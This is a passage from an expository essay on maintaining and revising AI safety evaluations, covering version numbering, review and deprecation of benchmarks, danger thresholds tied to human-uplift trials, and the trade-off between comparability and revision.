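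Linking is also impossible if nobody kept the old material. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) points out that a benchmark can still run when nobody can reproduce the claims once based on it. The International Network advises testers to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the version of the model and the code. It also recommends three-part version numbers, as in software. The first number changes with the design, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes.

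MLCommons requires anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade to give the version and the date, and allows comparisons only within one version and language. This prevents false comparisons, but unless results from different versions are linked, readers cannot follow a trend across them. METR keeps its old and new results side by side, so readers can see how much they differ.

### Review dates and who decides

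Testers can link versions only if somebody decides to make a new one. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it for decisions, and 196 ways to reduce those risks. McGregor, Lu and colleagues used the list to score 26 benchmarks on five measures, including longevity, which is how well a benchmark resists becoming unreliable over time. MLCommons (2026) reports that the median longevity score was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. These scores rest on expert estimates of how likely and how serious each failure is.

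MLCommons is building a system to renew AILuminate's prompts. It will use data to identify and retire prompts that no longer separate good systems from bad ones, instead of waiting for a fixed date. It will record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why. After each change, it will check that the prompts still cover all 12 hazard categories.

Such a system can keep updating its prompts without revising its categories. If the list omits a hazard, no prompt tests for it, so no drop in a statistic can reveal the omission. MLCommons's announcement explains how prompts enter and leave the test but gives no procedure for adding or removing a category. The categories therefore need a review on a fixed date, using evidence from outside the test, such as reports of harm.

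An annual review may be too slow, because at METR's latest doubling rate, the length of tasks that models can finish grows about tenfold in a year. A safety test could instead expire after six months, and developers would be barred from using its scores in a release decision until a named group renewed it. Someone would then have to defend keeping the old design. Renewals would regularly take up experts' time, though, and could become a formality.

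*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes criteria for such a review. Reviewers would check whether scores have reached the ceiling, whether the questions have leaked into training data, whether some classes dominate the test, and whether the answer key has too many errors. The paper cites a check of MMLU's virology questions that found errors in 57% of those examined. Reviewers would also consider whether the task still matters, whether its assumptions still hold, and whether its labels have changed meaning. The paper deliberately sets no numerical limits, so reviewers can use their judgement but could also put off a decision.

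Under one proposal, a benchmark's makers, who know it best, wouldn't always decide alone when to retire it. Users and outside researchers may be better at noticing that an assumption has failed, and some benchmarks no longer have anyone in charge. In the EU, the AI Office would review tests of dangerous capabilities and publish a list of those that developers should stop using. Each entry would give the reason, a timetable, a replacement and advice on reading old results. Makers could appeal, and independent experts would sit on a review board.

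The three-part version numbers could determine who approves each change. The maintainers could fix bugs themselves, but changing the categories or the scoring rule would require a new first number and the agreement of a named board with outside members. A board can be slow or come under the influence of the companies it deals with, so it should publish its reasons.

Official guidance so far focuses on running tests well. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that prompt format and similar factors can change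 results in ways the statistics miss. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in over 500 runs and found that harmless rewording could make AI agents fail. They asked NIST to recommend repeated runs under varied conditions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, according to the International Network. The Network's own guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, of safeguards and of how much a model helps people with a task, although many decisions about dangerous models depend on these tests. The guidance does not specify who may change a hazard category or a danger threshold.

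### Defining the line by the danger

When a safety policy defines danger as a test score, such as "50% on this test", the test becomes very hard to replace because the policy has no meaning without it. A better policy would describe the danger first and treat the test score as evidence for it.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a rubric that rates how far a response legitimises harm and how far it enables harm. One document defines the levels of the rubric, and another specifies which levels count as a violation. MLCommons can therefore revise either document without changing the other.

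A developer could treat a danger line the same way. Suppose that its policy calls a model dangerous if at least 20% of beginners complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help. Trials with four models give these results:

| Model's test score (%) | Beginners who succeed (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 5 |
| 50 | 7 |
| 60 | 12 |
| 70 | 28 |

A success rate of 20% falls about halfway between the last two rows, so the threshold on this test is a score of about 65. Suppose that a later model scores only 60, but it can interpret photographs of a failed experiment, and 25% of beginners succeed with its help. Under the policy, this model is dangerous, and the developer has to lower the threshold. If the policy had mentioned only the score of 65, the developer could have released the model without violating it.

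Trials with people are slow and expensive, and a verbal description of danger leaves a developer room to argue about whether a model meets it. A number is harder to reinterpret after an unwelcome result, so the developer could keep a numerical threshold. A model that crosses it would get the stricter safeguards unless a trial shows that they are unnecessary, but a score below the threshold would not prove that the model is safe. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises policymakers to demand evidence that supports the claim a company actually makes.

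### The case for leaving tests alone

Regulators need comparable scores over time to tell whether models are becoming more dangerous, and researchers need them to tell how fast. Every revision to an evaluation interrupts that series of scores. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that tests with changing content are less vulnerable to saturation and leaks but make results harder to compare.

Revision can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose a chatbot's violation rate on a test's original prompts rises from 2% to 6%, but the test's makers have meanwhile switched to easier prompts, on which the rate is 2%. The published rate then appears unchanged. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that companies have little reason to retire tests on which their models do well. By the same logic, a poor score gives companies good reason to call for a revision.

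These are good arguments against unannounced and unlinked changes, but weaker ones for keeping a faulty test, because its scores may not track changes in the danger. For example, if a filter leads models to add disclaimers, AILuminate's score for medical advice can improve every year while the advice stays just as wrong.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise borrowed from exams such as the SAT. The organisers replace a fixed share of the secret questions in each round and publish the retired ones, which nobody may use for new scores. If they replace a fifth each time, neighbouring versions share 80% of their questions, which can serve as anchors for comparing scores. After five rounds, all the original questions may have been replaced. But small errors in linking each version's scores to the next accumulate. If each link is uncertain by 1 point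 and the errors are independent, a comparison across five links is uncertain by √5, or about 2.2 points.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from inspecting the ones in use. McGregor and colleagues accept that a private test may be less useful to researchers than one they can download, and recommend secrecy mainly for tests that inform real decisions.

To stop revision from hiding a bad result, an evaluation's makers can announce each change before they test the next model, then run that model on both versions and publish both scores. This roughly doubles the cost of that round. The comparison works only while the old questions remain secret, because once models have trained on them, scores on the old version will overstate progress.
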